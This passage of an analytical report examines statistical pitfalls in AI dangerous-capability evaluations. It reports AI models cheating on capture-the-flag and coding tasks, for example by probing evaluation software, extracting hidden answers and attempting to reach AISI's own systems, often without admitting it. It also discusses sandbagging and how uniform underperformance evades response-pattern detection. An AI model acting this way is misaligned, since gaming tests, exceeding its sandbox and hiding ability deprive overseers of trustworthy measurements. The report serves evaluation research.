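In an invented example, model A passes 40% of a suite under scaffold 1 and 68% under scaffold 2, while model B passes 60% and 62%. An evaluator who uses only scaffold 1 finds B ahead by 20 points, and one who uses only scaffold 2 finds A ahead by 6. The table compares these scores with the regression's predictions if d were zero, treating all tasks as equally difficult.

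| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, actual score | 40% | 68% |
| Model A, prediction if d is zero | 47% | 62% |
| Model B, actual score | 60% | 62% |
| Model B, prediction if d is zero | 53% | 68% |

Moving to scaffold 2 raises A's log-odds by 1.16 and B's by 0.08. Without the model-by-method term, the regression estimates the average gain of 0.62 for both models, so it ranks B above A under both scaffolds. Chance could produce some of the difference between the gains. If each score comes from 100 independent tasks, the difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, but with 25 tasks it is 1.3 times.

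Which model is more able depends on how ability is defined. Analysts often require each model's d terms to average zero over the methods they tried, which makes θ the model's average performance. By this measure B is more able, with an ability equivalent to a score of 61%, compared with 54% for A. But an attacker who could choose the scaffold would get 68% from A and 62% from B. A dangerous-capability evaluation should therefore report the predicted score under each model's best method instead of θ.

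One approach is to estimate a model's ability separately for each configuration. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), Meta's benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, treats each model at each thinking level as a separate test-taker. The ability estimates for several models or model families differed by 0.6 to 0.9 log-odds units between their lowest and highest thinking levels. On a problem of typical sensitivity, 0.9 units could be the difference between a 39% and a 61% chance of success. Gemma 4 31B's estimate rose by about one unit when the researchers turned on thinking at a medium level. These estimates apply only to the configurations tested, so they don't show what a model could do in others.

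Analyses like these need a record of every model's result on every task, because total scores cannot show whether two models failed the same tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such records, partly because they can reveal formatting effects unrelated to the ability a benchmark is meant to measure.

### What several methods leave hidden

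With two or more methods, the regression can estimate how a model's response differs between them. It cannot estimate the part of the response that is the same under every method. Suppose a third model, C, passes 40% under scaffold 1 and 42% under scaffold 2. C may be weak and insensitive to scaffolds, or it may be as strong as A but decline a large share of the tasks under both. The regression fits both explanations equally well, because subtracting the same amount from each of C's d terms and adding it to C's ability leaves every prediction unchanged.

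A loss that affects all models under all methods is indistinguishable from task difficulty. For example, if every scaffold in a study lacks a tool that one task requires, that task will look very hard.

The rule that each model's d terms average zero settles these questions by assumption. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) discusses the same assumption for the wording of questions. It argues that changes in wording, settings and context shift a model's performance systematically, whereas the standard theories of testing treat errors as random. In its equations, ability is identifiable only if the shifts from different natural wordings average zero. That may be reasonable for wording, since a paraphrase can raise a score as easily as lower it, but it is much less reasonable for refusals, short token budgets and deliberate underperformance, which all tend to lower scores.

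In *GIM*, five language models judged the answers, and their leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. Patel and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating an effect for each judge and setting the five effects to sum to zero, which made scores from different judges comparable. But if all five judges were too lenient, the correction would not detect it. Each judge's effect is also the same for every model, so if one judge misread one model's style of answer, the error would count towards that model's estimated ability.

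Frontier regression, which economists use to compare firms with the most efficient ones, drops the assumption that errors average zero. For AI scores, the equation would be

observed log-odds = best achievable log-odds + noise − u, where u is never negative.

The loss from imperfect elicitation is u. Quantile regression has a similar aim and fits a high percentile of the scores, such as the 90th, instead of the average. Either technique would be better suited than ordinary regression to estimating what a model can do at its best. But if all of a model's scores are low, that estimate has to come from other models with similar traits, such as training compute. A large u could then mean hidden ability or poor training. The analyst also has to assume a shape for the distribution of u to separate it from noise, and the dispute over capture-recapture showed how much such an assumption can matter.

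Analysts using statistical models can also claim more than the evidence supports if they do not say what the results are meant to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) fits mixed models, a class of regression that includes the kind described here, to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two language models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population. Mixed models estimated accuracy in that population more precisely than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions.

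Safety decisions also require generalizing from the methods an evaluator tried to the methods an attacker might try. Even if a benchmark's questions are roughly a sample of similar questions, two scaffolds that an evaluator happened to have hardly represent everything attackers could build, so an error bar that allows only for new questions can be far too narrow.

### Using the pattern of passes and failures

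Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, adds a measure of how informative each task is. Its most common form for AI benchmarks is

log-odds of passing = a(j) × (θ(i) − b(j)),

where a(j), the discrimination, is how sharply task j separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. Two models that pass the same number of tasks can therefore get different ability estimates, as Jo and Wilson point out, if they fail tasks with different discriminations.

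The fitted equation also gives the probability of each model's whole pattern of results. A model that fails easy tasks while passing hard ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total score is ordinary. An evaluator can therefore learn something about d from a single method, provided d varies from task to task.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on models whose normal behaviour they had already measured. They first fitted the equation to responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, which measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. They then told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either on every request or on only some. They call this sandbagging, although the models were exaggerating their caution rather than hiding a skill. An auditor who did not know which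 runs were affected flagged improbable response patterns, using a threshold that would also flag 10% of models responding normally.

| Where the model exaggerated its caution | Share of runs flagged |
|---|---|
| In its weakest category of harm | 90% |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every request | 35% |

A model that is more cautious on every request looks much like a model that is naturally strict, because in the equation, the same shift on every task is indistinguishable from a change in θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed outside information to detect this shift, so they compared each model's new estimate with an earlier one and caught 84% of the runs with uniform caution. An evaluator testing a new model has no earlier estimate, and having one would not help if the model was just as cautious then.

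The pattern test might work less well for hidden skills. A model that deliberately failed only the hardest tasks it could do would pass easy tasks and fail hard ones, so it would look like an ordinary, weaker model. The researchers also warn that models trained to evade the test could be harder to catch than models following an instruction.

These methods need many models as well as many tasks, and few models are at the frontier at any one time. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks may give unreliable rankings when there are few models or their abilities are not normally distributed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw signs of instability even with their large set of models. They fitted the equation separately to two halves of the set and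 selected the 25 tasks with the highest discrimination in one half. Those tasks kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding mild prior assumptions raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

### How partial pooling can hide a resistant model

When each model has only a few results, analysts often use partial pooling, which draws noisy estimates towards the group average. If τ is the standard deviation of the true values across models and σ is the standard error of one model's own estimate, then

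pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Pooling moves a noisy estimate most of the way to the average but barely changes a precise one. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, which are common when each attempt is expensive, because it makes estimates more stable and less likely to fit noise. Pooled estimates are more accurate on average across models, but many of those models are ordinary, and an evaluator may care most about an unusual one.

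Suppose fine-tuning typically raises a model's log-odds of passing a task by 0.5, and the true gains vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.3. A new model passes 20% of a large suite without fine-tuning. It is unusually resistant to prompting, and fine-tuning would raise its score to 75%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The table shows what the evaluator would estimate if the measured gain equaled the true gain.

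| Evidence about the new model after fine-tuning | Estimated gain in log-odds | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the evaluator uses the group average | 0.5 | 29% |
| About 20 tasks, with pooling | 1.0 | 41% |
| About 530 tasks, with pooling | 2.3 | 71% |
| Either number of tasks, without pooling | 2.5 | 75% |

With 20 tasks, pooling lowers the estimate from 75% to 41%. If a score of 60% required extra safeguards, the evaluator would clear a model that should have them. The measured gain is a warning sign, because it is 3.4 standard deviations above the value expected from the other models. Assuming a distribution with heavier tails, or a mixture of ordinary and resistant models, would lower the estimate less. Reporting the unpooled estimate as well would at least show readers how much pooling changed the result.

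The pull is strongest when every model tested so far has been ordinary, because the analyst then estimates a small τ. Grouping models by family would not reliably prevent this. Che and colleagues' unlearned versions of a single base model differed widely in how much capability prompting failed to reveal.

With little data, prior assumptions about how much models differ can affect the estimates as much as the data do. One of Luettgau and colleagues' examples compares GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a prior on the spread between models with a scale of 0.1 log-odds units, or about 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50%. The estimates stayed close to the raw scores because the example used thousands of questions. The same prior could have a much larger effect on a suite of 20 expensive tasks.

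### Taking the best score over many methods

To estimate a model's best performance, an evaluator can run several methods and report the highest score. This reduces underestimation, since only one method has to suit the model, but luck tends to inflate the highest score. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 60% under each of five scaffolds. If the evaluator runs each scaffold on 50 tasks and the results are independent, the highest score will average about 68%. The inflation is smaller when all the scaffolds face the same tasks, because the scores then rise and fall together.

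Picking the higher of two scores inflates some models' results more than others. If the scores of models A and B in the invented example are their true pass rates, the higher of two scores on 50 tasks will average 68% for A and 65% for B. Scaffold 2 is so much better for A that it almost always scores higher, so luck adds little to A's result. B's two scaffolds are nearly equal, so the evaluator tends to pick whichever had the luckier run. This reduces A's lead from its true value of 6 points to about 3.

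The evaluator can correct this with held-out tasks, by choosing the best method on one half of the suite and reporting the model's score with that method on the other half. Luck on the first half then can't inflate the reported score. With 50 tasks in each half, the evaluator would choose the worse scaffold for B about 42% of the time, but this would lower B's expected score by less than a point. Held-out tasks also correct for prompts that the evaluator adjusted after seeing particular tasks fail, whereas rerunning those same tasks would not. The score is still only a lower bound on the model's ability.

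Counting a task as passed if any method succeeds makes sense for capture-the-flag tasks, where a model can hardly guess a long hidden string. But on questions with four options, a model that guessed independently under each of five methods would get 76% of them right at least once. Such a score needs a correction for guessing, or a rule such as McFadyen and colleagues' requirement of two successes in five runs.

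### Whether attack success rates are comparable

The number of attempts also affects attack success rates, which researchers use to compare how easily people can get models to produce harmful output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. The first rate was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the comparison does not show which method is more effective.

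The number of attempts per request can change how two models compare, even when both get the same number. One model might have a 10% chance of complying with every request, while another always complies with the same tenth of requests and refuses the rest. Both score 10% on a single attempt. After 50 independent attempts per request, the first model has complied at least once with 99.5% of requests, and the second still with only 10%. Before comparing the models, an evaluator has to choose a number of attempts that matches the threat, such as how often a real attacker could try.

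Errors in judging can also create differences between models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected rate as

observed rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

where t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The observed rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for one model, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. An evaluator who measured t and f separately for each model could recover the true rate as (observed rate − f) / (t − f), which gives 50% for both. One overall accuracy figure for the judge is not enough.

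The test requests may not measure what the researchers intended. One study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests that supposedly broke a policy on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break the policy for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

### Calibrating on models with known ability

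Adding attempts or methods will not reveal an effect that lowers all of a model's scores equally, so the evaluator needs some models whose ability is known independently of the test. With a password-locked model organism, the evaluator can directly measure how much of the known ability a test finds. In the regression, the evaluator can fix the model's ability, θ, at its known value. The part of the score not explained by θ or the tasks is then the effect of the method on that model.

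Detection rates estimated from these counts are often imprecise. If an evaluation reveals the capability in 14 of 20 independent model organisms, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 88%. Even an evaluation that reveals it in all 20 could miss 14% of such models.

Comparing a released model with its helpful-only version gives a more limited form of calibration. Suppose the released model passes 20% of a suite and the helpful-only version passes 50%. If removing refusals left ability unchanged, refusals lowered the released model's log-odds of passing by about 1.4. The comparison cannot reveal ability that neither version shows, so 50% is only a better lower bound on the model's ability.

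An evaluator who applies a detection rate to an ordinary model has to assume that the model resembles those used for calibration. There is reason to doubt this, because rates do not carry over well even between artificial cases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested three versions of the instruction to be cautious on every request. Their pattern test flagged 18–20% of runs under two versions and 70% under the third, which added an incentive. An evaluator who calibrated the test only on the third version would have overestimated its detection rate on the other two by more than a factor of three. The auditing game's blue team could use training access to detect one artificial sandbagger but misclassified another made from the same base model.

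A fairer check is to leave out one type of model organism at a time and see whether the detection rate for the remaining types predicts the result for the one left out. If the predictions fail, the evaluator should not apply an average rate to an ordinary model. Even if they succeed, the rate may still be wrong for models that conceal an ability in a way nobody has yet built into an organism.

For ordinary models, evaluators can check an estimate of hidden ability directly only after someone finds a better elicitation method. They can record in advance how much hidden ability the calibrated rate implies, then compare that figure with what the better method brings out. If the first evaluators of GPT-4 Turbo had recorded an upper estimate of 30%, its later score of 71% would have proved them wrong. But if the better method had found no more ability than theirs did, their estimate could still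 have been too low, because both methods could have missed the same ability.

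## Effects on danger estimates and threshold decisions

AI companies' safety policies often set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one gets stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse, isolated the model more strictly during development and began monitoring its full runs. If its tests had missed the ability, OpenAI would have had much less reason to take these steps.

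### The same clean result from two models

Suppose that an evaluator gives a model a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability before testing it, and that the test never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability. If the test detects it with probability 0.9, it misses 30 of them, so 730 models get a clean result and 4% of those are dangerous. If the detection probability is 0.3, the test misses 210, and 23% of the 910 models with a clean result are dangerous. In general,

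chance of capability after a clean result = 0.3 × (1 − p) / [0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7],

where p is the detection probability.

The test found nothing in either case, so the evaluator's report would be the same. The evaluator would need seven independent clean results to bring the chance that the second kind of model has the capability below 4%.

An evaluator may know that both kinds of model exist without knowing which kind is being tested. If they are equally common, the average detection probability is 0.6, and a model with a clean result has a 15% chance of being capable. That rate is correct for all cleared models together, but it is almost four times too high for the first kind and about a third too low for the second. Clearing every model with a clean result would let through 120 dangerous models in every 1,000 tested, and 105 of them would be of the second kind, whose abilities are hard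 to elicit.

### How strong a clean result has to be

Whether a 4% or a 23% risk is acceptable depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from L, the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. A developer should release the model only if the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1/L. A clean result therefore has to multiply the odds by no more than

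1 / (L × odds before the test).

A 30% chance corresponds to odds of 0.43. If a dangerous release is ten times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the test's detection probability must be at least 0.77, so after a clean result the developer could release the first kind of model but not the second. If it is a hundred times as bad, the detection probability must be at least 0.98, and a clean result would not justify releasing either.

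By this reasoning, a developer may need strong safeguards even when its tests are inconclusive. OpenAI applied its High capability safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and use a command line, as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model met its threshold for High capability, which was that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that several developers have been unable to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models, and concludes that current tests cannot rule out any given harmful capability.

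Kaur is more optimistic about tests for common kinds of harm. In a red-team evaluation, testers send a model requests intended to provoke harmful output, and a clean result means none succeeded. Kaur compares a worrying rate of harmful output with a rate half as high and calculates how many independent prompts would have to produce no harmful output to shift the odds toward the lower rate by a given amount.

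| Worrying rate of harmful output | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |

The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts, enough for a useful conclusion in the first row but not in the others. Two equally dangerous models can belong in different rows, because the same prompts may draw harmful output from one far more often than from the other. Suppose the worrying rate is 1 in 100 for one model and 1 in 1,000 for the other. If we start with a 30% chance that each model has its worrying rate, 520 prompts with no harmful output lower that chance to 3% for the first model but only to 25% for the second.

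Kaur also calculates that, for a worrying rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts provides evidence of safety 1.4 times as strong as that from a run with a single harmful output. A single harmful output still favours a lower rate, because one would expect about five at the worrying rate and between two and three at half that rate. Since both results point towards safety, the comparison does not mean that a clean run would outweigh a known failure. A single reproducible success counts for far more than a clean run when the question is what a model can do at all.

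A test with no harmful output is also weak evidence about prompts unlike those tested. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful output is below 0.57%, but only for prompts drawn from the same source. The bound also depends on counting independent trials correctly. An expert who tries a hundred approaches, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial of the procedure.

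A high success rate against dangerous models also doesn't make a test informative if it succeeds almost as often against acceptable ones. Kaur compares a procedure that elicits harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones with another that elicits it from 90% and 85%. One clean result from the first procedure is stronger evidence that a model is acceptable than five from the second. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models with a known capability but almost never report how often their procedures elicit it. If the model under test recognises evaluations and the reference model doesn't, that rate will also be too high an estimate for the model under test.

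### A mathematical model of danger tests

These calculations treat dangerous capability as present or absent. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) instead place it on a scale, so they can ask how far a test underestimates a model's dangerous capability and how late it detects that models have crossed a threshold.

The scale measures the severity of what a model can do, and each test targets a particular level on it. The model has a true level, y_t, which the evaluator can't observe. The model fails every test above that level. The evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which the model passes a test. If a model can do something at level 7 but passes nothing above level 5, the estimate is 5.

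The test sensitivity, r(y), describes how thoroughly the tests cover the scale around level y. In a thin slice of the scale with width du, the chance of detection is r(u) × du. For the estimate to be no higher than ŷ, the tests must miss in every slice between ŷ and the true level. Multiplying the chances of all those misses gives

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from ŷ to y_t, and F(ŷ) is the probability that the estimate is ŷ or lower. Putting the threshold in place of ŷ gives the chance that the evaluator misses a model that has crossed it.

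If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, the integral is k times the distance between ŷ and y_t. The average underestimate is then

(1 − exp(−k × y_t)) / k,

which approaches 1/k as models become more dangerous. It starts out smaller because the estimate cannot fall below zero. With k = 2 the evaluator eventually underestimates by half a unit on average, and with k = 0.5 by two units.

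Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Danger ranges from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and its true level rises by one unit per time step. Their results match sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. They then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to build good tests for severe dangers, so both sensitivities fall to 0.1 above level 6. The lag is the average delay between a threshold crossing and its detection, counting only detected crossings.

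| | Chance of missing the crossing entirely | Lag, in time steps |
|---|---|---|
| More sensitive tests, full coverage | Close to zero | 0.5 |
| Less sensitive tests, full coverage | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| More sensitive tests, weak above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Less sensitive tests, weak above level 6 | 40% | 1.27 |

For the less sensitive tests, weaker coverage shortens the average lag even though it makes the results much worse. The tests miss many crossings they would otherwise have detected late, and missed crossings don't count towards the average. An evaluator who judged a testing programme only by how quickly it had caught past crossings could therefore mistake a decline for an improvement.

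When Bova and colleagues put the threshold in the range where both sets of tests are weak, both miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, so high sensitivity at lower levels helps little. The opposite arrangement, with weak tests up to level 6 and strong ones above it, still catches most crossings if the strong tests are sensitive enough. But it delays detection by about one time step and greatly underestimates how dangerous models are as they approach the threshold, which leaves little warning.

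Tests that were accurate in the past may still come to underestimate danger. In one simulation, competition leads companies to cut spending on new tests as models improve. The early tests keep the underestimate small until models outgrow them, shortly after they cross the danger threshold. The underestimate then rises suddenly, and the chance of detecting the crossing becomes very low. The simulation assumes that spending falls, so it is not evidence that this will happen, but it shows how a good record could give false confidence.

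### When sensitivity differs between models

In the paper, r(y) is a property of the tests, so two models at the same level of danger have the same chance of going undetected. One can extend the formula by giving each model its own sensitivity. Suppose the same tests have a sensitivity of 2 for half of models and 0.5 for the other half, and the evaluator uses the average, 1.25, for every model.

| Distance past the threshold | Missed when k = 2 | Missed when k = 0.5 | True average | Predicted from the average k |
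|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 13.5% | 60.7% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| 2 units | 1.8% | 36.8% | 19.3% | 8.2% |
| 5 units | 0.005% | 8.2% | 4.1% | 0.2% |

Among models five units past the threshold, the evaluator expects to miss about one in 500 but actually misses one in 24, about 21 times as many.

Averaging sensitivities underestimates misses because the chance of a miss falls exponentially with sensitivity. At this distance, raising k from 1.25 to 2 reduces the chance of a miss by at most 0.2 percentage points, since it is already almost zero, while lowering k from 1.25 to 0.5 raises it by 8 points. The reduction in misses from high-sensitivity models therefore doesn't offset the increase from low-sensitivity models, which account for more than 99.9% of all misses. A single value of k would have to be 0.64 to predict the correct miss rate, which is much closer to 0.5 than to the average of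 1.25.

The prediction is too low by a factor of 1.3 at one unit past the threshold, 2.4 at two units and 21 at five. The average therefore gives the largest relative error for models furthest past the threshold, although the absolute error is largest for models closer to it, at 11 percentage points for those two units past.

The average sensitivity also gives too small a figure for the average underestimate. Far up the scale, the evaluator underestimates half of the models by 0.5 units and the other half by 2, for an average of 1.25 units. The average sensitivity is also 1.25, which predicts an underestimate of only 1/1.25, or 0.8 units.

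If sensitivity changes between model generations, the apparent trend in danger will also be wrong. Suppose the true level rises from 5 to 8 over four generations while the average underestimate grows from 0.5 to 2, perhaps because a fixed token budget restricts newer models more. The average estimate rises only from 4.5 to 6, half as fast as the true level. If the underestimate grew by more than one unit per generation, models would appear to become safer while they became more dangerous. Bova and colleagues mention this possibility, but their formulas do not include it.

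### Assumptions behind the formula

The exponential formula also requires that failing the harder tests gives no information about whether the model will pass an easier one it is able to do. That is reasonable if tests miss the capability for unrelated reasons, such as a missing tool in one and an ambiguous instruction in another, but not if the model refuses every task that looks like an attack. In that case k is zero, and the tests miss the model however far past the threshold it is.

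Real danger may not fit on a single scale either. A model that is moderately good at long-term planning, deception and hacking could pose a greater threat than one that excels at only one, and which model is more dangerous may depend on who is using it. Bova and colleagues leave combinations of capabilities to later research.

Bova and colleagues also had difficulty relating their sensitivities to published evaluations from METR and Apollo Research, because those evaluations report pass rates on groups of tasks, which do not translate directly into a detection rate at each level of danger. They say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and describe their numbers as purely illustrative, so the lags and miss rates are not forecasts. The form of the argument still applies to real evaluations, particularly the point that the chance of a miss can be small on average but large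 for some models.

### Cheating and overestimates

To keep the mathematics manageable, Bova and colleagues also rule out false positives, so in their formula a test can underestimate a model but never overestimate it. Cheating makes this doubtful. In July 2026 AISI published an analysis of attempts to cheat on its capture-the-flag tasks, such as attacking a system outside the task or probing the evaluation software for the answer. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that AISI gave each of five models 475 runs. The Decoder lists the share of runs in which each one tried to cheat:

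| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The difference between the highest and lowest cheating rates is about three times its standard error if the runs are independent, but the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance. The rates did not rise or fall with capability. AISI thinks they depend substantially on how developers trained each model, so an evaluator can't correct for cheating by assuming that stronger models do more of it.

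All the rates are lower bounds, because AISI used an automated monitor that may miss some attempts. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them would not have been a reliable check. Reading their reasoning was not reliable either, because they often cheated without writing anything about it. Some models did consider whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

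An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI believes its manual reviews have kept such cases out of its published results. Evaluators who check less carefully are more likely to overestimate a model's capabilities, and this risk may grow if models learn to cheat in ways that are harder to spot.

Newer models differ even more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test. On CheatBench, a different test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the lowest rate was 11%, for Opus 5.5, and the next lowest was 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking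 how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Like detection probability, the rate of cheating depends on both the model and the test, so none of these figures would give the false-positive rate of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

False positives change what both a pass and a failure mean. Let f be the chance that a model without the capability passes, for example by cheating undetected. The table again uses the 30% prior and compares the two detection probabilities from the start of this section at two invented values of f.

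| Detection probability | False-positive rate, f | Chance of capability after a pass | Chance of capability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 97% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 93% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 39% | 27% |

In the last row, a pass would raise the evaluator's estimate from 30% to 39% and a failure would lower it to 27%, so the test hardly matters. In the second row, a failure is still good evidence of safety, but a third of the models that pass lack the capability.

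A measured detection rate can therefore be misleading without the false-positive rate. Engineers who use sensors to look for damage in structures have the same problem. If they lower the signal strength that counts as damage, they find more real cracks but also get more false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that inspection methods' detection rates can be compared only if their false-alarm rates are equal. Similarly, a test may seem to detect a capability more reliably in one model than in another only because the first model cheats more.

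Bova and colleagues' estimate is especially vulnerable to false positives because it uses the highest level passed, so a single undetected cheat on a severe test would determine the result. Suppose that an AI model's true level is 4, the threshold is 5, and false passes occur at a rate of 0.1 per unit of the scale. The chance of at least one false pass between levels 5 and 10 is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%, so the evaluator would often apply strong safeguards to an AI model that did not need them. In the version of their model that tracks danger over time, the estimate never falls, so the error would last until the true level reached the estimate.

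Overestimates for some models do not cancel out underestimates for others. If a weak model crosses a threshold by cheating and a strong one refuses the same tasks, the evaluator puts safeguards on the wrong model, even if the average score for the two is correct.

It is not always clear which way cheating biases a score. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

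| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as success would credit the model with tasks it may be unable to do. But counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which nobody tested. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data on several of the longest tasks. Cheating can also be evidence of a different dangerous capability. AISI once set a cyber task that was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems through code it ran on an outside service. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems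 had been less secure.

METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the model below even the lower High threshold in that area. METR's judgement may well be right, but the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, so the judgement was less independent of OpenAI than one based on METR's own measurement would have been.

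## How evaluators can allow for differences between models

Evaluators have remedies for most causes of uneven detection, but each remedy deals with only one or two of them.

| Response | Source of difference it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and fixing the setup for each model | Prompts, answer formats, tools | Staff time for every new model |
| Larger token budgets | Runs that end too early | Up to 20 times as many tokens in AISI's cyber tests |
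| Testing a helpful-only version | Refusals | The developer has to train and protect another version |
| The same fine-tuning for every model | Unequal practice, suppressed knowledge | About 7 to 32 times the cost of direct testing, for one small model |
| Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations | Sandbagging | A demonstration for each kind of dangerous task |
| Trying the method on model organisms | None directly, but it helps estimate what the method misses | Building the organisms, which may not resemble ordinary models |
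| A safety margin | Whatever the other remedies leave hidden | Safeguards on some models that do not need them |

### Equal effort and best effort

Evaluators can make an equal effort, giving every model the same prompts, tools, budget and fine-tuning, or a best effort, adapting all of these to each model until its scores stop improving. Equal effort is better for comparing models, and best effort is better for finding out how dangerous one of them could be.

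The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a common use of equal effort in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. A developer compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer concludes that it is safe too. The Forum recommends prompting both models in the same way and checking whether refusals or sandbagging explain a low score.

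Without that check, the comparison can make a more dangerous model look safer. Suppose the older model can do 50 of 100 hazardous tasks and the test detects 90% of its ability, for a score of 45. If the test detects only 40% of the new model's ability, the new model will score about 40 even if it can do every task, and the developer will release it.

Evaluators' chances of detecting a capability probably differ less between models when every model gets the same preparation, such as fine-tuning on the same data before the test (train-before-test), than when every model gets the same prompts. Instead of using the same method for every model, evaluators could also spend the same number of hours adapting the setup to each one and take the final score from held-out tasks. They would still be more likely to find capabilities in models similar to the ones they already know.

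Decisions about safeguards call for evaluators to try as hard as they can to bring out a model's capabilities, because a capability threshold depends on what the model can do, not on how it ranks against other models. The Forum describes two more expensive kinds of assessment for this purpose. Developers can test whether a model supplies something experts believe attackers now lack, such as guidance in laboratory work. They can also have novices attempt a harmless simulation of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model helps.

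Best-effort scores are poor evidence about which of two models is more dangerous, since evaluators may have worked much harder to draw out one model's capabilities. OpenAI's comparison had this problem because it fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate its worst case but did not fine-tune the rival models. A regulator who wants to compare models and also estimate how dangerous each could be could ask for two scores per model, one from a standard method and one from the best method anyone found. If both scores come from held-out tasks, the difference between them gives a rough minimum for how much capability the standard method missed.

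### AISI's elicitation protocol

AISI has tried to make best effort more systematic with a checklist for elicitation experiments. Before starting, researchers choose a baseline to measure improvements against, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a pilot study. They also keep answers to the test tasks out of the material they use to develop the method. They then find and fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed attempts.

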